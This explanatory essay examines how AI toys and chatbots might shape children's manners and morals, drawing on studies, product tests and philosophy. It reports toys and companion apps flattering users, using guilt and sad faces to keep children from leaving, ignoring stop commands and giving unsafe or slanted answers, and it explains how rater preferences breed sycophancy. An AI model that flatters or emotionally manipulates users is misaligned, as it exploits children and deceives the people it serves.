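| Google's Pretty Please, as Voicebot describes it | "Please" and "thank you" | Adds a compliment and carries out the request | One remark |

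The companies set these rules, and parents could choose whether to turn them on.

The strict version should get almost every child to say "please", since she wants her song and the device won't play it otherwise. But the device could also become a cue for the word, so that she says it only to Alexa. The praise is a weaker consequence. In Voicebot's example, a user politely asks for a five-minute timer, and the assistant replies, "Thanks for asking so nicely", before starting it, which for a child in a hurry is mostly a delay. Williams and colleagues also expect that users will eventually find such feedback annoying and say "please" less often as a result.

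Neither company seems to have published evidence of whether children said "please" more often, either to the device or to anybody else.

The closest published test of a strict assistant used adults. In *If You Ask Nicely* (2018), Bonfert, Spliethöver and colleagues built a digital assistant that rebuked impolite commands. According to the University of Bremen's *Polite interaction with language assistants*, it would not carry out requests that were too rude. Williams and colleagues' summary of the results says that people said "please" more often, but liked the assistant less and thought it less deserving of politeness.

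So the policy increased the behaviour but weakened one of the reasons for it. A parent who withholds dinner until a child says "please" may get a similar result for an evening, but she can explain why people like courtesy. An assistant would have to pretend to have feelings to claim that it deserves courtesy.

### Saying "please" and being polite

Williams and colleagues also argue that people can learn to say "please" without becoming more polite. "Please play my song" is still a command, and earlier research found that requests beginning with "please" tend to seem less polite. "Could you play my song?", which linguists call an indirect request, is gentler because it is phrased as a question.

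They therefore suggested changing the wake phrase, the words that make a device start listening. Thirty students each gave a robot four food orders and had to start with either "Hey Pepper" or "Excuse me, Pepper". Those who said "Excuse me" made an average of 3.7 of their four orders indirectly, compared with 2.3 for those who said "Hey". This is weak evidence because each group had only 15 people, and the students were not children.

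In *Fresh Start*, Wen, Hanson and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment that also measured how people spoke to each other. Sixty-nine adults passed ten food orders to a robot and, after each one, told a human driver where to take it. The table shows how often they phrased requests to the robot indirectly and how often they said "please" to the drivers.

| Words they had to say to the robot | Indirect requests to the robot | "Please" to the drivers |
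| --- | --- | --- |
| "Hey Pepper" | 68% | 14% |
| "Excuse me Pepper" | 74% | 29% |
| "Pepper please" | 27% | 46% |

People who had to say "please" to the robot mostly followed the word with a command. But they also said "please" to the drivers about three times as often as people who had said "Hey". The evidence for that difference was moderate, and the evidence for the other differences in the last column was inconclusive. The wake phrase had no detectable effect on how often people phrased requests to the drivers indirectly, which they did between 74% and 86% of the time in every group.

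These adults carried the word "please" over to people but not the politer phrasing, perhaps because they were already about as polite to the drivers as they were going to be. The whole task took five to seven minutes, and participants turned from the robot to a driver after each order. "Please" may have still been fresh in their minds, so the result gives little evidence of how they spoke the next day.

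A bear that praised a child for saying "sorry" would have the same weakness as a device that rewards "please". She might say "sorry" to Sam more often without returning the truck any more often.

### A nonsense word that children taught their parents

Hiniker, Wang and colleagues tested carry-over in children more directly in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (2021). They had an animated character on a tablet teach the word "bungo" to 22 children aged five to ten. A hidden researcher controlled the character, which said that it sometimes began to speak very slowly and that "bungo" would remind it to speed up. The researchers had made up this use of the word, so any child who later used it that way had almost certainly learned it from the character.

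A second character then slowed its speech, and afterward the child's parent and a researcher the child had not met did the same. None of them mentioned the word. Parents tried it again at home, usually within a day, and emailed a description of what happened.

| Whom the child was talking to | Children who said "bungo" |
| --- | --- |
| The character that taught it | 22 of 22, eight of them after reminders |
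| A second character | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| A parent in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| An unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| A parent at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The totals differ because some parents did not complete their part of the study. The unfamiliar researcher always came after the parent, so children might have tired of the word by then. But more than half used it again at home, which makes that less likely.

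The children used "bungo" differently with different listeners. With the second character, they said it matter-of-factly. With a parent, 11 of the 13 who used it turned it into a game, and several parents later called it an inside joke. One girl grinned at her mother and said, "You're not a robot!" before trying the word. Two children found their parent's slow speech upsetting or annoying and told the parent to stop. Most children sat through the stranger's slow questions without comment, although some smirked or glanced at their parents. They had probably noticed the slow speech but thought it was inappropriate to say "bungo" to a strange adult.

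Carry-over was easier in this experiment than it would usually be. The parents gave the character's exact cue, which they would hardly ever do in ordinary conversation, and they sped up when the child said "bungo". The word therefore still worked, and the child gave up nothing by saying it. To share a truck with Sam, she has to notice for herself that he is waiting and then give up the truck.

The difference between parents and strangers may also matter for rudeness. If a commanding tone carries over in the same way, parents will hear it long before teachers do. A mother could then be right that her son orders her about as he would a voice assistant, even though he is polite to his teacher.

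### When the robot is rude

Children might also learn manners by copying how a machine talks. In an experiment reported in *“No, I Won’t Do That”* (Maj, Grzybowicz and Kopeć, 2024), groups of Polish schoolchildren watched a researcher ask a humanoid robot to imitate a cat. The robot agreed in front of some groups and told others, "No, I won't show a cat! But I can show a dog." Each child then used a tablet to choose a message asking the robot to imitate another animal. Of the 185 children with usable data, 33% of those who had seen the robot refuse chose a command, compared with 17% of those who had seen it obey.

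The children may have copied the robot's bluntness, or they may have concluded that a robot that refuses requests needs firmer instructions. Children who attributed fewer mental states to the robot were also more likely to choose a command (33% compared with 18%). So were children who were told the robot was called Ada (35%) rather than Adam (16%). If the same pattern holds for voice assistants, a female voice might give children extra practice at ordering women about, although the experiment did not test how they spoke to women.

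A later study by Maj and two colleagues found less imitation. The robot reacted to an attempt to photograph it, politely with some children and in a commanding way with others. The 251 children, aged 7 to 12, then chose how to respond. SWPS University, where the researchers work, reports that children almost always answered the polite robot politely and that most were polite to the commanding robot too. It concludes that children's existing manners outweighed imitation.

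The results are compatible, since most messages in the first study were also polite after the refusal. Together they suggest that one encounter with a blunt robot makes some children a little blunter towards it and leaves most as polite as before. Neither study shows how the children spoke to their friends afterwards, or what happens after a year with a rude toy.

### What might carry over from the bear to Sam

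Short phrases seem to be what children are most likely to carry over from a machine to people. Children learn them quickly and lose nothing by trying them out, most readily on other machines and on their parents. If the bear often asks "Do you want a turn?", the child will probably soon say it at home, perhaps in the bear's voice. This could be useful, given the results of the 1979 experiment on teaching children to share in words.

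It is harder to predict whether she will say it to Sam. None of the carry-over studies tested children with a friend or sibling, who is more familiar than a researcher they have just met but less indulgent than a parent. Sam may also have his own bear with different phrases, and the two children could end up swapping phrases.

There is much less evidence that behaviour carries over to people when it requires a child to give something up. The children who gave away stickers did so during a session with a generous robot, and nobody observed them in class afterwards. Nobody tested for carry-over in the hiding-tortoise study either.

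No one knows how long carry-over lasts, either. The longest delay in these studies was about a day, for "bungo" at home, and most of the others measured behaviour in the same session. Spending an hour a day with a toy bear for months could give a child much stronger habits than any laboratory study has produced, but she could also get bored with the bear in the second week and forget what she picked up from it.

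A convincing study would give some children a bear that praises sharing and others a bear that is equally friendly whatever they do. Observers who didn't know which child had which bear would watch the children play with friends before the bears arrived, after two months with them, and two months after the researchers took them away. The study would need about 64 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (half a standard deviation). Existing studies have been smaller. Hiniker and colleagues had 22 children altogether, Park and colleagues 40, and Vollmer and colleagues 43.

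The observers should record how often each child shares, praises a friend for being kind, and stops speaking to a friend who has grabbed something.

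## Rewards that no one chose: engagement and flattery

The bear's designers decided how it should respond when a child shares or grabs, but the child will say hundreds of other things to it. She will boast, complain about Sam, ask for another story and say she is going outside. The bear answers each time, and an answer she enjoys may lead her to say or do the same thing more often. This is unintended reinforcement if nobody decided to encourage that behavior.

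Flattery can undermine a rule that the designers wrote. Suppose a toy bear is programmed to go silent for two minutes when a child grabs a truck from another child, Sam. After the silence, she tells the bear, "I only took it because Sam had it for ages." A bear that runs on an agreeable language model may well reply, "That makes sense!", which rewards her for excusing the grab that the silence was meant to penalise.

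A company can also choose a reward without considering how it affects a child's conduct. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robot Miko 3 offers a "daily bonus" of gems that children can exchange for stickers. The company presumably wanted children to come back every day. If the gems also make a child slower to leave the robot when a friend calls, perhaps nobody wanted that effect.

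### How a training reward becomes a child's reward

In training, a reward is a number that a computer uses to adjust a model. For a child, the reward is the pleasant reply. She never receives the number, and the people who trained the model probably never measured her pleasure. But the training reward can still lead to hers:

1. An AI company has a model write two answers to the same message, and an adult rater picks the better one.
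2. The company trains a second program to predict the raters' choices. This program, called a reward model, gives every answer a score.
3. The company adjusts the chatbot to write answers with higher scores. If raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user, the chatbot becomes more agreeable.
4. A toy company puts the chatbot in a bear and adds its own instructions.
5. A child tells the bear something, hears a warm and approving answer, and says more things like it.

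A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters choose an agreeable answer over a frank one 55% of the time, and the model wrote both kinds equally often before this training. In a standard version of the method, the odds of an agreeable answer end up at 55/45 raised to the power 1/*β*, where *β* is a setting that limits how far the model can move from its original behaviour. The model writes agreeable answers 55% of the time if *β* is 1, but if *β* is 0.1, the odds rise to about 7.4 to 1, or 88% of the time.

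Researchers call the result sycophancy, or flattery, which is a tendency to agree with and praise users regardless of merit. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too flattering. The company partly blamed a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The teddy bear Kumma ran on GPT-4o by default when Murray and colleagues tested it later that year, after the update's withdrawal.

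The last step has the least evidence, because nobody has measured whether children say more of whatever a flattering toy approves of.

A toy company could also train a model to prolong conversations, using children's own reactions directly as the training reward. Common Sense Media says that toys collect data on what makes a child engage or disengage, and that many toy companies use children's data to improve AI models. It gives no example of a company training a model to prolong conversations.

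### Four tests of toys on sale

Two advocacy groups and two universities have tested toys that were on sale in 2025 and 2026. The advocacy groups are PIRG, the US consumer group where Murray and colleagues work, and Common Sense Media, which used its own staff. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes observations that Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson led in London. Dangol and colleagues ran their sessions at the University of Washington in October 2025.

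| Test | Toys | Who talked to them | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murray and colleagues | Grok (a plush rocket), Kumma, Miko 3 | Adult researchers, with the user's age set to five on Grok and Miko 3 | Questions on sensitive topics, attempts to leave, conversations of up to an hour |
| Common Sense Media | Grem, Bondu, Miko 3 | Staff using accounts with stated ages of 6 to 13 | Set questions and free play |
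| University of Cambridge | Gabbo | 14 young children | Filmed play, then interviews with each child and a parent |
| Dangol and colleagues | Grok, Grem, Gabbo | Eight children aged 6 to 11 | Two filmed sessions in small groups, with adults present |

Murray and colleagues also bought a fourth toy, Robot MINI, but it could not stay connected to the internet long enough to test.

In the first two tests, adults posed as children, so the results show what the toys say but not how a child would react. The other two involved real children but only brief encounters. The toys' answers also vary, so each reply is only a sample of what a toy might say.

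### When the child wants to stop

The toys sometimes accepted a goodbye. Kumma told a researcher who had to go, "That's ok", and added that it would be there whenever they wanted to talk. Grok sometimes said, "Catch you later, space explorer", but at other times it answered, "Oh, no. Bummer. How about we do something fun together instead?"

Miko 3 did more to discourage researchers from leaving. When one asked, "Can I go now?", it showed a scared face, covered it with its hands and suggested another activity. When asked how it would feel if the researcher left, it said, "I would feel very sad if you went away." When a researcher said they wanted to play with their friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the company had intended the video to keep children there.

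Common Sense Media found that Bondu sent several follow-up messages when a tester using an account for a six-year-old ignored it. Miko 3 misheard another tester and played "Mary Had a Little Lamb". The tester pressed the stop button twice, and both times the robot advised checking with a grown-up and resumed the song.

The children at the University of Washington had similar trouble. The Curio toys they used would switch off at the words "go to sleep", but not at "go to bed". One boy complained that his toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times."

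When a toy fails to respond, it can end up rewarding rudeness. One girl politely asked Grem to play a song, repeated herself, then banged on its head and ordered it to wake up, and eventually it played a song. Another child asked for a different song, didn't get it, and then said "stop". Shouting at or hitting the toy can seem to work even when the real problem was a slow internet connection.

Controlled research on appeals to stay after a goodbye has studied companion apps, which adults use for friendship or romance. ExpertClick's *AI Companions for Kids What Every Parent Needs to Know* reports that Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School analysed 1,200 farewells and found high rates of emotional manipulation. Roughly two in five of the apps' replies used a tactic such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or ignoring the goodbye. The researchers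 then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults, who sent up to 14 times as many messages after the most effective appeals as after a neutral goodbye.

The adults stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. The appeals also made them more likely to say they would give up the app. So a company that measured only the length of conversations could judge the appeals a success even when they irritated users.

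It isn't obvious which behaviour an appeal would reinforce in a child. If she says she is leaving, hears a sad voice, and gets a game when she stays, she may become more likely to stay. But if she finds the sad voice funny, she may repeatedly say she is leaving just to hear it. That would resemble how children hit the robot tortoise more when it hid for only seven seconds.

### When the child is unkind

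Dangol and colleagues have the best evidence on this because the children in their sessions were unkind without being told to be. They called the toys "ugly" and "dumb", joked about throwing one in the ocean, and repeatedly teased them. The toys stayed friendly and often apologised. When a boy said, "I'm smarter than you", the toy agreed that he was really smart, and he dismissed it as fake. When another child talked about killing Grok, the toy heard "killing rocks" and carried on cheerfully.

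The researchers argue that the lack of consequences allowed play to become increasingly hostile. In UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), Aayushi Dangol, who co-led the study, warns that such toys may "flatter the kids excessively" or manipulate them into attachment.

The friendly replies may have encouraged the insults, but the study can't establish this, because no group of children played with a toy that objected. The children also had other reasons to insult the toys. The toys kept ignoring them, insulting a talking rocket is funny, and the children were playing in small groups, where one joke leads to another.

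Dangol and colleagues ask whether toys could set boundaries, resist or signal discomfort. An angry robot amused some children, and a toy has no feelings to hurt, so a brief, dull response such as "I won't answer that. Do you want a story?" might work better than a protest.

In a comic, one boy gave the toy Grok a punishment that adults use on children. He drew it in water and explained that it was in "timeout" because it did not listen.

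When Common Sense Media's testers made remarks based on obvious stereotypes, the toys often began their answers with "That's not true" or "Let's be kind to everyone." So a company can make a toy disagree, at least about unkindness that is easy to recognise. A complaint that Sam is a crybaby and deserved to lose his truck would be a harder test, because the toy would have heard only one side.

### When the child asks what is right

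Common Sense Media's testers mostly asked the toys about danger and religion, rather than everyday matters such as whose turn it is. A tester with an eight-year-old's account told Miko 3 about jumping from a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. The robot's suggestions included "your roof, or a window", followed by a reminder to be safe. Like all its earlier replies, this one matched the tester's enthusiasm for jumping. Common Sense Media judged 27% of the toys' answers inappropriate for children. The testers were looking for problems, so an ordinary child would probably hear fewer such answers.

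Miko 3 was more careful about whether God is real, and told a PIRG researcher that a human could give a better answer. When researchers said that they didn't believe in God, Miko 3 and Grok both replied, "That's okay." Grok added that beliefs are about "what feels right for you". That view isn't neutral, though many parents would be happy with it. A family that regards its faith as true, and not just right for them, would disagree.

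A toy can pass on values through what it tells children. NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* tested a toy called Miiloo, which endorsed Beijing's claim to Taiwan and called it an established fact, although Taiwan governs itself and rejects the claim. This answer could have come from the AI company's training or the toy company's instructions.

A value that a toy learns through reward is harder to find. A parent can learn what Miiloo says about Taiwan by asking it once. But a single reply can't show that a toy approves of whatever a child says, because "Great idea!" is often a reasonable answer. The parent would have to compare its replies to opposite statements, such as "I'm going to give Sam a turn" and "I'm not going to give Sam a turn." If both get "Great idea!", the toy is flattering the child. Parents seem to miss even inappropriate remarks, since only 4% of those whose children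 used AI toys told Common Sense Media that a toy had made one, and another 33% weren't sure.

The two can also combine. A toy that stated a political opinion and then praised a child for repeating it would be using both.

### How the makers responded

PIRG's finding that Kumma would discuss sexually explicit topics in long conversations and explain how to light a match drew the strongest response. According to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI suspended Kumma's maker, FoloToy, the day after the report came out, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear. When PIRG tested it again in December 2025, it no longer gave either kind of answer.

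Curio, which makes Grok, Grem and Gabbo, told The Republic (*Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*) that it had "meticulously designed" guardrails and was working on a response to PIRG's findings. After Common Sense Media's tests, a Curio spokeswoman told Klein that using AI with children carries "a heightened responsibility". CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that Curio also supported clearer industry standards on emotional safeguards and independent evaluation. The makers of Bondu and Miko 3 did not reply to Klein, and Miiloo's maker did not reply to NBC News.

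Kumma's content improved, and a company can check content against a list of forbidden topics. Before that, Kumma had the worst record of PIRG's three toys on sex and danger, but it was also the least clingy when researchers said goodbye. A toy can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other, so a parent who reads that a toy has "strong guardrails" learns little about how it rewards a child.

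### Flattery after a quarrel

Flattery matters most for moral habits when a child has just treated somebody badly. The best evidence comes from adults. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

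They also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. If people like these rated answers for an AI company, their ratings would train the next model to flatter, even though flattery can damage a friendship.

The experiments measured what people said they would do after one conversation, not whether they apologised a week later. Adults can also describe a quarrel to a chatbot in their own favour. A five-year-old may be less skilled at this, but she may also be less likely to suspect that the toy bear's response is based only on her side of the story.

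Flattery differs from unconditional affection because it includes approval of whatever the child does. A mother can love a daughter who has just grabbed a truck from Sam and still tell her to give it back. If the girl complains to a flattering bear that Sam cried and got her into trouble, it may tell her how unfair that was, at a moment when a question about Sam might have led her to apologise.

Researchers could test this fairly easily. After an ordinary quarrel between two children, one toy would side with the child talking to it, and a second would ask that child what the other had wanted. Observers who didn't know which toy each child had used could record whether the children made up.

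### Habits these rewards could train

*A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* found only seven studies of generative AI toys for children aged five and under, and little or no evidence about how the toys affect children's development. Claims about what such toys teach are therefore inferred from product tests, research with adults and general principles of reinforcement.

Toys most plainly reward the habit of staying, through gems, new suggestions and appeals when the child says goodbye. Based on the experiments with adults, these appeals could plausibly delay a child's departure on a given afternoon. The experiments don't show that she would find it harder to leave the toy after a month of them, and a parent calling her to dinner may matter far more than the toy's sad voice. She might also copy the appeal and tell a friend that she will be very sad if he goes home.

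A toy's replies could encourage a child to confide in it or discourage her. When a Common Sense Media tester told Grem they felt they could trust it with their thoughts, the toy promised to be constantly available, which would probably encourage a lonely child to tell it more. In London, by contrast, Gabbo misheard a three-year-old who said "I'm sad" and replied, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." When a five-year-old said "I love you," it reminded the child to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." If these responses were typical, a child might stop telling the toy about her feelings. That could be good if she told her father instead, but worse if she concluded that nobody wants to hear about them. The Cambridge study filmed first encounters, so it can't show which would happen.

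A child who spends a lot of time with a flattering toy may also learn to expect agreement, and be angrier when Sam says no. The adults in Cheng's experiments became more certain that they were right, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. But a five-year-old hears "no" from parents, teachers and other children many times a day, which may be enough to stop her expecting people to behave like the bear. The concern would be greater for a child who has few friends and spends most of her afternoons with the bear.

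## Is it acceptable to shape a child's morals this way?

The company behind the sharing rule intends to shape children's conduct, whereas a flattering bear may do so without anyone intending it. Parents shape their children's conduct every day and few people object, but a company with a toy is in a different position. Whether it is acceptable for a company to do so depends on what the toy encourages and how it influences the child.

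### Five kinds of influence

Teaching gives a child reasons she can check and question. The bear teaches when it says, "Sam was still using the truck. Would you mind if he took yours?" and lets her argue.

Training changes what a child does through practice and consequences, whether or not she understands why. A toy bear trains her to share when it starts a game each time she does. Most toddlers learn to hold hands near a road in much the same way, so this kind of training isn't sinister in itself.

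The term "nudging" comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They define a nudge as a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters what people do, without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. Avoiding it must also take little effort or money. The bear nudges if it suggests a game for two whenever Sam is in the room, but readily switches to something else if she asks.

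Manipulation exploits a weakness or a false belief, and it often stops working once the person sees through it. A toy bear that tells a child it will cry all night unless she shares is manipulating her.

Indoctrination makes a person hold a belief so firmly that no reason against it could change their mind. Philosophers of education disagree about whether the method, the content or the teacher's intention matters most. A clear case would be a toy bear that tells a child every day that good children always share, and goes silent whenever she asks why.

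The bear's two-minute silence after a grab is training. It is hardly a nudge, because a child who loves the bear can't easily avoid the loss. A defence of nudges therefore doesn't automatically apply to the silence.

### The argument for permission

A defender of the bear could argue as follows:

1. Somebody or something will shape the child's conduct in any case.
2. The conduct that the bear encourages is good.
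3. The bear encourages it effectively.
4. Its means are no worse than those that parents and teachers use.
5. So the bear may encourage it.

In *Robotic Nudges*, Borenstein and Arkin discuss a very similar robot, which smiles when playmates share toys and looks disappointed when a child refuses. It might also steer a child towards children she doesn't usually play with, because young children tend to favour their own group. Borenstein and Arkin note that people widely accept nudging children, and that a robot won't lose its temper unless somebody programs it to. But they set out to raise the ethical problems and don't conclude that such robots are acceptable.

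The first premise is true, but it proves less than it seems to. Somebody will feed a child in any case, but that doesn't entitle a stranger to give her sweets. Borenstein and Arkin make a similar point about rewards, which people often accept from a parent but not from a stranger. The premise is a stronger objection to a parent who wants a talking toy with no moral influence at all, because when a child boasts to a toy about grabbing a truck, almost any answer may encourage or discourage her. If nobody chooses a policy for such answers, the toy will often end up with one anyway.

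Almost everyone agrees that sharing is generally good, but it is harder to decide when a child should share. Borenstein and Arkin acknowledge that ethical theories conflict, and use John Rawls's theory of justice as an example. Rawls held that inequalities of wealth and authority are just only if they benefit everyone, especially the worst off. He meant this principle for a society's main institutions, so it doesn't settle whether a girl may keep her birthday truck to herself for an afternoon. A cautious company would have the bear discourage snatching, which wrongs someone, and leave subtler questions about generosity to her family.

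The third premise is mostly unproven. Rewards can increase sharing while they last, but nobody has shown that a toy's rewards improve how children later treat one another. This also weakens the moral case, because an adult who accepts some distress or pretence to improve a child's character needs a reason to think it will improve.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Parents also praise children and sometimes go quiet, but a father who has gone quiet can still learn that Sam grabbed the truck first. Borenstein and Arkin, in *Nudging for Good*, cite a worry that a robot can persuade its user while the user can't persuade the robot. A bear that runs on a language model can at least process a child's objection, but if a timer controls the bear's silence, the objection won't shorten it.

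The same paper lists ten questions for judging a nudge. Some of them have the same answer for the bear's praise and its silence. In both cases, the child is young enough to be easy to manipulate, the nudge is meant largely to benefit Sam, and the company hopes to form a habit. The answers differ on whether the influence engages her reason and whether she suffers for not going along with it. Praise that mentions Sam gives her something to think about and doesn't penalize her for refusing to share, while the unexplained silence penalizes her without giving her a reason to share.

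Borenstein and Arkin say robots differ from human influences in two main ways. Designers can control what a robot does more precisely and predictably than one person can control another, and they can let users choose which behaviours to allow. The paper describes three arrangements: users opt in to a nudge, they get it by default but may opt out, or they can avoid it only by not using the machine. With a toy bear, though, the parent chooses whether the child is nudged. Opting in protects the parent's freedom, but the child may be able to avoid the nudge only by putting the bear down.

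The argument therefore makes a reasonable case for a toy bear that, at a parent's request, praises sharing and says why, but it doesn't justify the bear going silent without explanation.

### Whether the bear's influence can be open

An obvious remedy is to tell people what the bear is doing. Calboli argues in *Robot nudgers. What About Transparency?* that people in a liberal democracy should be able to detect an attempt to influence them, recognise its aim and resist it. Some nudges pass this test easily, such as the picture of a fly that airports put in urinals to improve men's aim. A default option on a form does less well, because people may notice it without realising how strongly it affects their choice.

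A robot could vary how much it explains to each person. A toy bear might tell a five-year-old, "The people who made me want children to take turns", explain more when she is eight, and give her parents the full rule. But Calboli points out that a robot could also measure which mix of nudging and disclosure changes behaviour most. If the child shares more when the bear hides its purpose, software that maximises sharing will learn to hide it. The company would have to decide in advance what the bear discloses and prevent the software from changing it.

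Calboli also imagines a woman with obesity who asks a robot to hide its nudges because she thinks she wouldn't lose weight if it were open about them. Even if people should be free to make that choice for themselves, a parent who chooses the same setting for a child is hiding the influence from someone else.

Openness also has drawbacks. People who feel watched or pushed may resist just to regain their freedom, and a toy that explained its purpose every time a child shared something would be tiresome. A five-year-old may hear the explanation without understanding what it means to be influenced. Her parents therefore need the details, and the bear's explanation to her should be short and true.

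### Pretended feelings

A toy bear that says "That hurt my feelings" tells the child something false. In *The crying shame of robot nannies*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) think some illusions like this are acceptable. A puppeteer makes young children believe that puppets have minds, parents join in, and no one is harmed. Sharkey and Sharkey consider the illusion a harmful deceit when it lures a child into a false relationship or leads parents to overestimate what the robot can do.

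The talking bear's hurt feelings differ from ordinary pretend play, though a defender could say that both are only pretence. When a child plays with an ordinary bear, she decides what it thinks and feels. A talking bear reacts without her input, even when they are alone together, so she may not know that anyone is pretending. The pretence is also meant to get something from her. If the hurt voice works only because she believes the bear is hurt, it is manipulation, even in a good cause.

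Some designers already use pretended pain. The robotic dinosaur Pleo cries out when mistreated, and Borenstein and Arkin ask whether its owner should be able to turn the cries off. A cry after a blow at least shows a child how an animal might react. It is harder to defend having the bear act hurt when the girl grabs Sam's truck, because she has hurt Sam.

### Rewards without reasons

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object to influences that bypass a person's reasoning, even when they leave her free to choose. A reward for sharing seems to bypass a child's reasoning, since it gives her a motive that has nothing to do with Sam.

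Adults have to begin with habits, as Aristotle saw, even if they want children to end up acting on reasons they understand. The British philosopher R. S. Peters called this the paradox of moral education. He thought habit and reasoning were compatible if adults formed the habits in a way that left room for reasoning later.

That reply defends parents well, because they usually give more reasons as a child grows. It defends the bear only if the bear does the same. If the bear still rewards sharing in the same way when the girl is eight, and never answers when she asks "Why?", it has taught her a habit without the reasons for it. The company could reduce the rewards over time and have the bear discuss hard cases instead, such as whether she must share with a boy who always breaks things.

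### The same rule in a million homes

A popular toy could bring odd views about sharing to a million families, while a parent with the same views affects only one. John Stuart Mill made a similar objection to state schooling in *On Liberty* (1859), fearing a system for "moulding people to be exactly like one another." Borenstein and Arkin come no closer to this objection than asking which ethical theory designers should build into a robot, given that the theories disagree.

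When one company sets a moral rule for many children, a mistake can reach all of them. Suppose 1,000 families each have a one-in-ten chance of teaching their child a mistaken rule, such as that telling an adult about a bully is always wrong. If their mistakes are independent, about 100 children will learn the rule, and they will meet 900 who learned something else. Now suppose one company sets the rule for all 1,000 children, with the same chance of a mistake. The expected number of misled children is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. If it is 1,000, none of these children will have a friend whose toy teaches a different rule.

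Defenders can reply that television and school readers already teach millions of children the same lessons, and that parents and playmates supply plenty of variety. Uniformity is also welcome on some matters, such as the rule against hitting people. Both points are fair, and they suggest limiting the toy to rules that nearly every family accepts.

Companies could instead let parents adjust the rule, but most people keep the default, so the company's choice would still apply in most homes. Competition between toy makers would help only if their toys differed, and many could run on the same few language models.

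### The child's right to an open future

In a 1980 essay, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have some rights that adults must save for them until they grow up. He called these "rights-in-trust". *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) gives his example of a baby's right to walk, which someone could violate by cutting off her legs before she learned to walk. Like a trustee looking after money, the people who protect these rights may have to guard them against the child herself, and sometimes against her parents.

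Parents could violate such a right by closing off choices about religion, work or how to live. A habit of sharing toys closes off very little, because a woman who decides at 20 that she was too generous as a child can become less generous. The objection has more force against a toy that teaches a child never to question a rule, or to wait for a machine's approval before she acts, because she would need her own judgement for almost any future she chose.

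*Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* reports considerable disagreement about how even genetic selection might threaten the right. Millum, in *No right to an open future*, argues that there is no compelling case for a distinct right of this kind, and that its valid claims rest on a child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. The dispute makes little practical difference for the bear, because a child has a strong interest in being able to reconsider what a toy taught her, whether or not she has a special right to do so.

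### What the bear might replace

Sharkey and Sharkey did not object to robots as toys, but they feared that machines would take over much of the care of young children, who need someone who can understand why they are upset. They quoted customer reviews of a Hello Kitty robot, which they couldn't authenticate. In one, which may have been a joke, a parent said her son hardly talked to her any more and no longer asked to go to the park, and she thanked the robot for making her life easy.

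They also describe how children look to a trusted adult to learn how to act. In one experiment, ten-month-old babies crawled over what looked like a drop if their mothers smiled and nodded, but backed away if their mothers looked afraid. A five-year-old who has just grabbed a truck may glance at her father in the same way. If he has left discipline to the bear, he may be looking at his phone instead of at her.

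A defender can reply that the bear doesn't have to replace anybody. Sharkey and Sharkey themselves say that occasional robot care may be no more harmful than a few hours of television, especially for a child with a secure relationship with her main carer. The harm depends on what the child would otherwise be doing. She loses little by spending an hour with the bear instead of watching a cartoon, but if she would have spent that hour playing with Sam, she misses the quarrels in which she would have learned to take turns.

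### Robots and virtue

The child also treats the bear well or badly, and philosophers disagree about how this affects her character. In *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*, Constantinescu, Uszkai and colleagues start from Aristotle's three kinds of friendship, which are based on usefulness, pleasure, or each friend's good character. The last, virtue friendship, requires friends who can deliberate and answer for what they do. A robot can't be this kind of friend, and a five-year-old can't yet either.

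Some argue that children play at friendship, and that this lets them practise affection, care and seeing things from another point of view. Many already do so with imaginary companions, which 65% of seven-year-olds in one study had had at some point. A robot could play a similar part if it didn't pretend to return a child's affection and told her what it can and can't do. Children should help to design such robots, and adults should take the blame when something goes wrong.

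This is a better defense of a bear that plays than of one that judges. A child with an imaginary friend supplies both sides of the conversation and can have the friend forgive her whenever she likes, but, as Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge, someone else has set a robot's responses. They also discuss the philosopher Shannon Vallor's worry about moral deskilling, the loss of moral skills through lack of practice. A toy that is always ready to play gives a child little practice at being patient with a friend.

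Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, argues that cruelty to a robot can be a real vice but kindness to one is not a virtue. Someone who enjoys beating a lifelike robot dog shows that they are cruel, although the dog feels nothing, but someone who cuddles it and gives it treats doesn't show that they are kind. Sparrow's main reason is that virtue, unlike vice, requires practical wisdom, which includes understanding how the world works, and a wise person knows that the dog can't benefit.

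Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, replies that vice needs knowledge too, since a person can't do wrong deliberately without knowing what he is doing. He also suggests that somebody might practise kindness on a robot in order to be kind to people later, although he doubts some of the premises this requires. Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald are more favourable in *Sympathy for Dolores*. They deny that robots have rights but argue that people should still give them some moral consideration, partly because relationships with robots can help people develop character.

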